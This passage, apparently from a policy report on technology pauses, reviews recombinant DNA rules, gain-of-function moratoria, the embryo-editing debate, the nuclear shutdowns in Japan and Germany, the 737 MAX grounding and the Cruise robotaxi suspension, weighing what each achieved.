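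The first guidelines were strict because researchers had little data on the risks. In 1977 a group of infection specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA researchers added to it. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by exposing mice to bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the next few years, until most experiments needed only local approval or none. In 1982 its committee considered making the rules voluntary but decided against it.

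This is probably the field's best example of a lasting safeguard, even though NIH removed most of the original restrictions. The committee loosened rules that tests showed were unnecessary but kept the system for deciding which experiments needed review. The guidelines are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) calls them the basis for much of today's biosafety framework, nearly 50 years later. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, not only genetically modified ones, and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

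Still, Asilomar was an easier test than the later cases. The danger turned out to be small, so the oversight system never had to stop scientists from doing rewarding but hazardous work. The people who wanted to do the experiments also wrote most of the rules. They covered laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, which would have been much harder to agree on.

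### Cambridge's own moratorium

In the summer of 1976, Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. Several of its own scientists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. On 7 July the city council asked for a three-month halt to such work and appointed a panel of residents to study it. The members included a nurse and an engineer but no one who worked in the field.

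The council extended the halt once. In January 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research under NIH's guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council passed an ordinance the next month that did so. NIH could impose its guidelines only on institutions it funded, but the ordinance applied them to everyone in Cambridge, including private companies. It also set up a local committee to oversee the work. The city still regulates recombinant DNA research.

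The biotechnology company Biogen moved to Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the industry's main centres worldwide, although some scientists had warned that local rules would drive research away. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were the main attraction, and they clearly outweighed any deterrent effect of the ordinance. Companies may even have preferred a city that had already debated the issue to one where a moratorium was still possible.

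### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a gene therapy meant for babies with a fatal form of the disease. Doctors injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working gene. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

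The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can halt any American drug trial regardless of who funds it, stopped all the gene therapy trials at the university's institute in January 2000. Its investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers and had treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. The institute's director, James Wilson, had a stake in a company that could have profited from the research. The university and a partner hospital each paid more than $500,000 in 2005 to settle a federal case without admitting wrongdoing, and Wilson accepted limits on his work with human subjects until 2010.

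The problem went well beyond Pennsylvania. When NIH asked other researchers who used similar viruses to check their records, they reported 691 serious adverse events. NIH's rules required them to report these at the time, but they had done so for only 39, or about 6 per cent. The figure makes the field look more reckless than it was, since researchers had told the FDA about many of the others and some patients were already very ill. But NIH had not been receiving most of the reports it required, and it discovered this only because a death prompted it to check.

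So the safeguards that followed were mostly meant to enforce a rule that already existed. The FDA demanded monitoring plans from the companies and universities running trials. In 2001 NIH aligned its reporting rule with the FDA's, which gave researchers 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction that the treatment might have caused, or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. The agencies later built a shared database, and the FDA recommended following some patients for up to 15 years.

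The new system was soon tested. In 2002 French doctors reported that a child they had apparently cured of a severe immune deficiency had developed leukaemia, and a second case followed. In January 2003 the FDA halted more than two dozen American trials that used the same type of virus, then let them resume case by case. The FDA could avoid halting the whole field because it could identify which trials shared the risk.

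The field recovered slowly, and the FDA did not approve its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, until December 2017. The delay was partly due to regulation, but the early viruses were also dangerous and researchers needed safer ones. Wilson's own laboratory discovered several, including the one used to carry the gene in a spinal muscular atrophy treatment that the FDA approved in 2019.

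That same year NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials and collecting its own safety reports, saying the FDA already did both. Safety reports must still go to the FDA. Some patients still die, and in July 2025 the FDA got the company Sarepta to stop shipping a muscular dystrophy therapy after two patients died of liver failure. Shipments for patients who could still walk resumed within weeks.

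### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute concerns the small part that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. Supporters want to learn which changes in a virus to watch for in nature, so that they can prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic.

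The dispute began in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding showed that they could make H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

The federal government acted only after laboratory accidents unrelated to those experiments. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The next month FDA researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. A third accident involved bird flu. These were failures of basic safety, and a ban on gain-of-function research would not have prevented any of them, but they gave people already worried about that research a chance to change policy. Their worry was not unreasonable, since leading laboratories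 that could mislay smallpox could presumably also lose a flu virus that had been made more contagious.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had money to pause voluntarily. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The letters covered 21 projects. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that ten of these later received exemptions, according to Francis Collins, the head of NIH. Almost half of the paused projects went ahead before there were any new rules.

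The pause gave the government time for a serious review. An advisory board of outside experts commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public symposia. In 2016 the board recommended an extra review for any project that could create a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen, and said oversight should apply no matter who funded the research. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department (HHS) adopted a framework that December. NIH lifted the pause the same day, after more than three years.

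The framework added a second review to NIH's normal process. If a funding agency expected a project to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, it had to refer the proposal to a panel at HHS. The panel applied eight criteria, including that researchers could work safely and that no equally effective, less risky method would answer their question.

Virologists were mostly relieved. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Paul Duprex of Boston University said he was pleased that colleagues would get some clarity after years in limbo, but hoped the process would not become too bureaucratic. Collins thought the framework changed little and called it a way of "regularizing the process".

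Critics of the research agreed with Collins that not much had changed, and they objected to that. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, pointed out that the criteria did not require benefits to exceed risks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a loophole in the test for safer methods. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain can easily become contagious, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal always passes that test. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University objected to an exemption for work described as disease surveillance and would have liked to see the framework working before the government ended the pause.

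### Three reviews in almost five years

By September 2022 the HHS panel had reviewed three proposals. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had stopped, and the panel approved both in 2018. It judged the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. Of the 11 projects that had not received exemptions, at most two went through the review process that the pause produced.

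Such a low number has several possible explanations. Very few scientists may want to do this work, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged those who do, which would count as a success. Some of the paused grants may simply have run out. NIH may also have failed to refer projects that belonged before the panel. GAO could not rule this out, because the panel saw only what a funding agency chose to send. HHS had also never defined when an agency should have "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result, and one expert told GAO that the phrase could mean anything from "more likely than not" to "certain."

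The panel's advice was not binding, but NIH added the conditions the panel recommended to the two bird flu grants. HHS kept the members' names and qualifications secret. Officials said that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in such research. That is a good reason to withhold names but a weaker one to withhold qualifications. In 2023, GAO asked HHS to define its terms and publish more about the reviews. HHS had done neither as of December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

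The most damaging dispute concerned an American grant for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH concluded that the research fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework. Some critics thought both applied, and the argument grew much more heated after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals. The grant would be a problem for the framework even if the virus came from an animal, because officials and critics disagreed about whether the same rules covered a well-documented project.

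### From the 2024 revision to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the framework with a broader policy, due to start a year later. It would require special review for more experiments, though fewer than under a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). For a while the two sides seemed close to agreement. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but complained about how little the public would learn, and that scientists who had warned against impeding useful research were also largely optimistic.

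The 2024 policy barely had a chance to work. In January 2025 the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. In February a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and his co-author called for a return to the 2014 pause, with an independent commission approving grants instead of NIH (Redfield and Moffit, 2025, *President Trump Should Reinstate President Obama’s Moratorium on Risky Biological Research*). In May, the month the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office until 2 September to write a replacement.

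NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reported that the list pleased almost nobody. It included many studies of bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and hardly any of viruses. According to 虎嗅网, about half the projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Ebright, who had welcomed the order, accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying it by not reporting the projects they managed. If he is right, the suspension stopped the wrong research because it relied on the officials whose judgement it was supposed to replace.

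The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces both the 2017 guidance and the 2024 policy. It forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to a useful drug. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after a review by a single new body, which should take about 90 days.

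Some of the changes address GAO's criticisms. The new body must name its members and report publicly every year. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers declared that the rules did not apply, so it no longer depends entirely on what NIH sends it. A false declaration can cost an institution its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the funding agencies set up the body themselves, and its verdicts are still only recommendations.

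The distinction between banned and reviewable research is unclear. Suppose a scientist studies how tuberculosis bacteria survive an antibiotic, and the work has some chance of producing a more resistant strain. She has to decide whether that chance is "substantial" and whether the strain could seriously harm society, then sign a statement that could end her career if officials disagree. Lipsitch, who has spent years asking for stricter rules, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had been among the optimists in 2024, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond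 to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

Meanwhile the 2025 suspension continued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that researchers' projects would stay paused until agencies had published guidance and created the review body. 虎嗅网 reported that the 40 projects were still paused in mid-September, fourteen months after NIH had stopped them. The review body was due by 18 October. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 17 November and January 2027.

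### Heritable genome editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. Most scientists treat this kind of editing differently from ordinary gene therapy because the changes can pass to the person's own children. The children could not have consented, there were safer ways to protect them from HIV, and He could not be sure he had made only the changes he intended.

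Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade what He Jiankui had done, but carried no criminal penalty. Within days, the government ordered him to stop. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter, was one of them. The group suggested that governments pledge not to allow it for an initial period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad agreement within its society. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the editing tool CRISPR, preferred strict regulation because she thought an indefinite moratorium offered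 no route to responsible use.

Governments never adopted the global moratorium. In 2021, an expert committee set up by the World Health Organization recommended an international registry of trials and a way for whistleblowers to report illegal work, but the organisation cannot compel countries to follow the advice.

Since March 2021, China's criminal code has punished anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in serious cases, with up to seven years in prison for the worst. Ethics rules issued in 2023 extended formal review from hospitals to universities and research institutes. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, criticised the rules for saying too little about private ventures. That gap is notable because He Jiankui had founded companies and worked largely outside his university's supervision. The criminal penalty is still a much stronger deterrent than China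 had in 2018, but it came from the scandal rather than a pause, and China would probably have adopted it without any call for a moratorium.

In May 2025 three international bodies representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Their concern had shifted from one rogue scientist to several American start-ups that were raising money to work on embryo editing. The moratorium would last twice as long as the five years suggested in 2019, even though that period had just ended without agreement on either safety or public consent.

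### Questions that someone could answer

The pauses differ in what they set out to learn and whom they asked.

| Pause | Question | Who had to answer | Time limit | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Which precautions suit which experiments? | NIH committee and the Asilomar meeting | Early 1975 | Voluntary worldwide, then NIH grantees |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Should the city allow this work? | Residents' panel | Three months, extended once | Everyone in the city |
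| Gene therapy, 2000 | Is each trial safe to resume? | FDA | None | Gene therapy trials at one university institute |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Which experiments are worth the risk? | Advisory board, then the White House and HHS | None | Federally funded work |
| Gain of function, 2025 | Which work should lose funding? | White House science office | Four months, missed by ten | Federally funded work |
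| Heritable editing, 2019 proposal | Is it safe, and does society accept it? | No single body | About five years | Countries that chose to join |

A clear question helped most when scientists could test the answer. The mouse experiments of the late 1970s gave NIH a reason, which even worried people could accept, to relax its rules. The advisory board of 2014 had a harder task because comparing risks with benefits required knowing how often laboratories have accidents, and the Congressional Research Service notes that no single source collects accident reports. The benefits are just as uncertain. GAO found in 2026 that experts broadly agree that the research carries risks but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. More time would not have resolved these uncertainties without better data, and a national system for reporting laboratory accidents might have been the most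 useful thing the 2014 pause could have produced.

Lasting oversight also depended on whether the responsible body stayed in existence and had real authority. NIH's recombinant DNA committee could keep revising its rules for decades, and the FDA can halt a trial by law. The gain-of-function panel could only give advice, and only on cases that other officials selected. These bodies differed more in legal power than in expertise, and that difference is probably the main reason reporting duties in gene therapy survived while three successive administrations rewrote the rules on pathogens. Researchers who expect the next president to change the rules again have less reason to take the current ones seriously.

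A deadline seems to work only if missing it has consequences for the people who set it. Cambridge's halt would have lapsed if the council had done nothing, so councillors had to finish the review or vote publicly for an extension. When the White House missed its deadline in 2025, the suspension continued, and the scientists bore the consequences.

### Private money and foreign laboratories

Rules on recombinant DNA pushed some work abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, because American rules required a level of containment that was hard to find in the United States. This was fairly benign, since the team wanted a more secure laboratory rather than laxer rules. Their rivals at the company Genentech avoided the restriction by using a gene built from chemicals, which the guidelines did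 not then cover, and succeeded first. Bills in Congress to extend NIH's rules to industry had failed, though most companies followed the rules voluntarily.

The gap in oversight is larger now. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Most of it does not involve making pathogens more dangerous, but neither the 2014 pause nor the 2025 suspension could have stopped the part that does. Universities can also pay for experiments themselves. In October 2022, Boston University scientists published work on a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus, and the university said it had funded the experiments itself and did not need NIH's clearance. GAO noted that the federal programme regulating the most dangerous pathogens did not cover the hybrid either.

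These cases show that other routes exist, but they don't show that the pauses caused researchers to take them. Nobody has counted how many projects changed funders after 2014. In one respect the pause reached further than a domestic law might have, because it held up work by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had American funding. He told Scientific American in 2017 that he hoped to resubmit his proposals to NIH, so he had evidently not fully replaced that funding.

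The 2026 policy goes somewhat further by requiring institutions that take federal money for life sciences to report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that others fund. Those reports could provide the missing count, though agencies may treat them as confidential business information. Institutions without federal funding receive only "strong encouragement" and a warning that ignoring the policy may hurt later applications. The administration acknowledges that it needs new legislation to go further. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a similar gap for synthetic DNA and urges Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science.

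Embryo editing seems to be the research most likely to move abroad. Every year since 2015, Congress has renewed a ban on the FDA considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban covers private companies as well as grantees, but only in the United States. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans to follow He Jiankui's example, which Russia's health ministry called premature. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with about $30 million, had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not proceed to a pregnancy unless research showed the technique to be safe, which leaves the company to judge when the research has shown this.

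## Whether lives were saved: reactors, airliners and robotaxis

The effects of stopping reactors, airliners and robotaxis are easier to measure than those of a research pause, because nobody can count the pandemics a pause may have prevented. Governments register nearly every death, investigators study every airliner crash, and California requires robotaxi companies to report collisions. Researchers can use these records to estimate how many people were saved by stopping a technology and how many died from its replacement. Substitution matters more here than it did for chatbots, because people cannot go long without electricity or transport, and some alternatives are deadlier than what the authorities stopped.

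### Cold and hot homes in Japan

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. The government stopped reactors in areas with a high risk of earthquakes, then gradually stopped the others as the public grew more worried. By May 2012 Japan had lost all its nuclear power, which had supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity. Power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants and raised electricity prices to pay for the fuel.

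Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because of the higher prices. They used monthly records from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014 and compared regions that had relied on nuclear power to very different degrees. In the Tokyo region, which had got 28 per cent of its power from reactors, household electricity prices rose 38 per cent in four years. In Chugoku, which had got 3 per cent, they rose 15 per cent. Power companies needed a ministry's permission for each increase, so prices rose at different times in different regions, for reasons unrelated to household demand.

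Neidell and colleagues found that a 10 per cent price rise led households to use about 3 per cent less electricity two months later, with a stronger response in winter. A day below freezing raised the month's death rate by about 0.67 per cent compared with a mild day, and freezing hours killed more people when electricity cost more. From these results, they attributed 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities to higher prices, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths over the same period.

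The national figure is less certain than the figure for the cities because it assumes that people elsewhere had similar weather and reacted to prices in the same way. The price effect was also statistically significant only below 0°C, and Sapporo, in the far north, accounts for more than half of the freezing hours that residents of the 21 cities experienced. Many homes in the north burn kerosene or gas for heat, but the result held when Neidell and colleagues left out the northern regions.

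The government also asked people to save electricity, with targets of up to 15 per cent, and told them to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C or use fans instead. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different targets and linked the campaigns to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly on very hot days. That is about seven times the yearly national figure from the price study, which found no significant effect in hot weather. He and Tanaka calculated that prices explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use.

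The two studies measured different influences, so both could be right, but adding their totals would probably count some deaths twice. The true death toll remains very uncertain. If He and Tanaka are even roughly correct, much of the harm came from the speed of the shutdown. A country that loses almost a third of its electricity in fourteen months has little time to build replacement capacity, so it has to ask people to use less.

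Neidell and colleagues argue that the closures killed more people than the accident. They cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Together these slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths in the cities, so the claim depends on the national extrapolation. Comparing the closures with the past accident is also the wrong way to judge them, because their benefit was a lower chance of another accident. If the closures did cause 4,500 deaths in four years, they would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in that time to save as many people as they killed. Including deaths from the extra air pollution would raise the number of accidents they had to prevent.

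### What Japan's new regulator required

Japan did get a much stronger regulator. Before the Fukushima accident, the agency that inspected reactors belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The independent Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it in September 2012 and brought in new standards the following July. Operators had to reassess the worst earthquake and tsunami each site might face and protect the plant against them. They also had to add backup power and cooling, and build a separate control centre in case terrorists destroyed the main one. The standards applied to older reactors too.

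Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has enforced its new safety standards against companies with a lot to lose. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident, 14 had restarted under the new standards by the end of 2025, the first in August 2015.

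This is a lasting safeguard, but Japan probably didn't need to stop every reactor to get it. The US nuclear regulator ordered American plants to add backup equipment in March 2012 and let them keep running meanwhile. American plants mostly face smaller tsunamis, and Japanese companies surely worked faster because they could earn nothing from an idle reactor. Still, Japan could have closed its most exposed sites first and given the rest a deadline. That would have left more electricity for the first few winters and summers.

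### Coal smoke in Germany

Germany had no reactor accident in 2011, but within days of the Fukushima disaster the government took eight older reactors offline. By the end of May it had decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022. The decision largely restored a plan from about 2000 that the government had only recently relaxed. In May 2011, the country's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima, although some of the oldest had little protection against an aircraft crash.

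Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how much electricity each power plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. They used a machine learning model trained on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants.

| Source of electricity | Average change per year caused by the closures |
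|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 terawatt-hours |
| Hard coal | +28.5 terawatt-hours |
| Net imports | +10.2 terawatt-hours |
| Gas | +8.3 terawatt-hours |

Jarvis and colleagues calculated the extra pollution from the additional fuel each plant burned, and found that it caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. A cruder method gives a similar answer. Our World in Data, a research publisher, estimates that coal causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost all from air pollution. At that rate, the additional hard coal alone would cause about 700 deaths a year.

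Jarvis and colleagues also used readings from pollution monitors near power plants, which gave about half the damage, equivalent to about 540 deaths a year. This method counted only people within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5 per cent of the population, so it missed pollution that travelled further. But there are other reasons to treat 1,100 as a high estimate. The working paper put the total cost of the closures at $12 billion a year, while the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), put it between €3 billion and €8 billion. Deaths still accounted for most of the cost.

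The German closures did reduce the risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. If the closures cost $12 billion a year, they would be worth it only if they prevented an accident that expensive every 28 to 63 years. If they cost €3 billion a year, they would have to prevent one every century or two. By 2011 the world had seen two accidents of the highest severity in around 15,000 years of combined reactor operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 750 years. German reactors may differ from that average, but their risk would have to be at least three times higher for the closures to break even.

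### The dispute over German renewables

Defenders of the closures dispute that coal replaced nuclear power. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call the claim misleading because Germany reduced both coal and nuclear generation while wind and solar grew. This trend is consistent with the findings of Jarvis and colleagues, who estimated how much further coal generation would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open.

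A better objection is that Germany would have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) makes this argument and calls it "revisionist history" to suppose that Germany would have closed coal plants first and built the same renewables anyway. If that is right, some of the clean electricity in the comparison exists only because the reactors closed.

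Jarvis and colleagues considered the possibility that the closures led Germany to build more renewable power. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 per cent. They took the difference to be 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2017 and reran their model with that much less renewable power in the case without closures. If the 30 terawatt-hours had built up evenly, they would have averaged about 17 a year, or a third of the lost nuclear output. As a rough guess, that might cut the 1,100 deaths to about 750. Germany already guaranteed wind and solar producers a price above the market rate, so it is unclear why investors would have needed the closures to build even more than this.

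Campaigners on the other side also make doubtful assumptions. WePlanet (2026) estimated that the closures caused 24,000 premature deaths, but it assumed that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues found that hard coal replaced just over half.

Nobody can tell from these estimates who died. A doctor can say that a patient had a heart attack, but not that coal smoke from a particular plant caused it. This may explain why the German debate was mostly about prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best", as Jarvis put it in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*.

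### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a much stronger case for stopping a technology. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, was among the last to act, on 13 March.

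Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. If the nose rose too steeply, MCAS pushed it down by moving part of the tail. But MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS then forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

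After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change. In December 2018, the FAA estimated internally that about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. Officials thought they had time because the estimate covered thousands of aircraft over several decades, but the second crash came three months later.

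The grounding lasted twenty months in the United States, partly because reviewers kept finding other problems. FAA pilots discovered in a simulator that a computer fault could also force the nose down, and reviewers later found wires in the tail close enough together to risk a short circuit. On 18 November 2020 the FAA published the changes that airlines had to make before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

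| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares two and switches off if they disagree |
| It could activate again and again | It activates only once each time the nose rises too far |
| It could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the controls |
| A warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most aircraft | The warning works on all of them |
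| Wires in the tail were too close together | Airlines separate them |
| Pilots knew little about MCAS | They train for failures in a simulator |

Airlines also had to test the sensors on each aircraft and fly it once without passengers. These requirements are far more precise than the changes that governments asked of chatbot developers, and an inspector can check every one.

The aircraft's record since then suggests that the repair worked. Before the grounding, the MAX had two fatal crashes in about 500,000 flights, or four per million, compared with about 0.2 per million for earlier 737s. In the five years after its return, it made several million flights without a fatal crash. At the old rate, even three million flights would have led to about twelve fatal crashes. Better-informed pilots may account for some of the improvement, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

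It is harder to say how many lives the grounding itself saved, because Boeing would have changed the software anyway. The fleet had been making about 8,600 flights a week, so at four crashes per million flights, another year in service would have brought one or two more crashes and perhaps 300 deaths. That rate is based on only two crashes, though, and pilots were already more alert to the danger, so the real number could be much lower.

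Passengers also had a safe alternative, because the MAX was a small enough part of the world's fleet that airlines could cover many of its flights with other airliners. If the grounding had led many passengers to drive instead, it might have caused deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result.

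### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and the law gave the agency more control over who did that work. It also required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS and protected employees who reported problems. After two years, new airliners would also need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, but in December 2022 Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX in return for some other safety features.

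On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, although the hole was big enough for a person to fall through. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody recorded the removal, and workers put the panel back without the four bolts that held it in place.

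The accident did not involve MCAS, so it is not evidence that the earlier repair failed, but it does show how little the reform had changed in Boeing's factories. The 2020 law mainly covered how the FAA approves designs, while the missing bolts were a manufacturing error. The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks, but the agency did not issue that rule until April 2024. In 2025 investigators blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with the company's repeated record-keeping lapses.

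The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the day after the blowout. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines began flying the aircraft again two days later. United and Alaska found loose bolts on other aircraft, so the grounding removed a danger. The grounding lasted under three weeks because mechanics knew where to look and could finish an aircraft within a day. The FAA also limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month, which put pressure on Boeing without keeping inspected aircraft on the ground.

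### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

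Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said that Cruise had shown only the first part of the video and had not mentioned the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play all of it but had connection problems, and that they relied on the video instead of mentioning the dragging themselves, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm found no proof that staff had intended to deceive the DMV. Cruise later admitted in a criminal settlement that it had given federal regulators a false report.

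On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The second was probably the stronger argument for a full suspension. Cruise could address a software fault by changing the software, and it recalled 950 cars to do so. But the DMV depended on Cruise for evidence that a change had worked, and it no longer had much reason to trust the company.

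Nobody can tell from crash records whether the suspension saved lives. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human driving would produce only about 0.06 deaths over that distance. Cruise could have been twice or half as dangerous as human drivers and still have had no deaths. Its passengers presumably turned to human drivers or to Waymo, its main competitor, and the effect on safety depends on which they chose.

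Cruise never returned to driverless service in California. It stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November, and it later resumed limited testing with safety drivers. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, blaming the cost and growing competition. The suspension made both worse, but Cruise was already losing a great deal of money. The public never found out whether Cruise's driverless service would have been safe after its problems were fixed.

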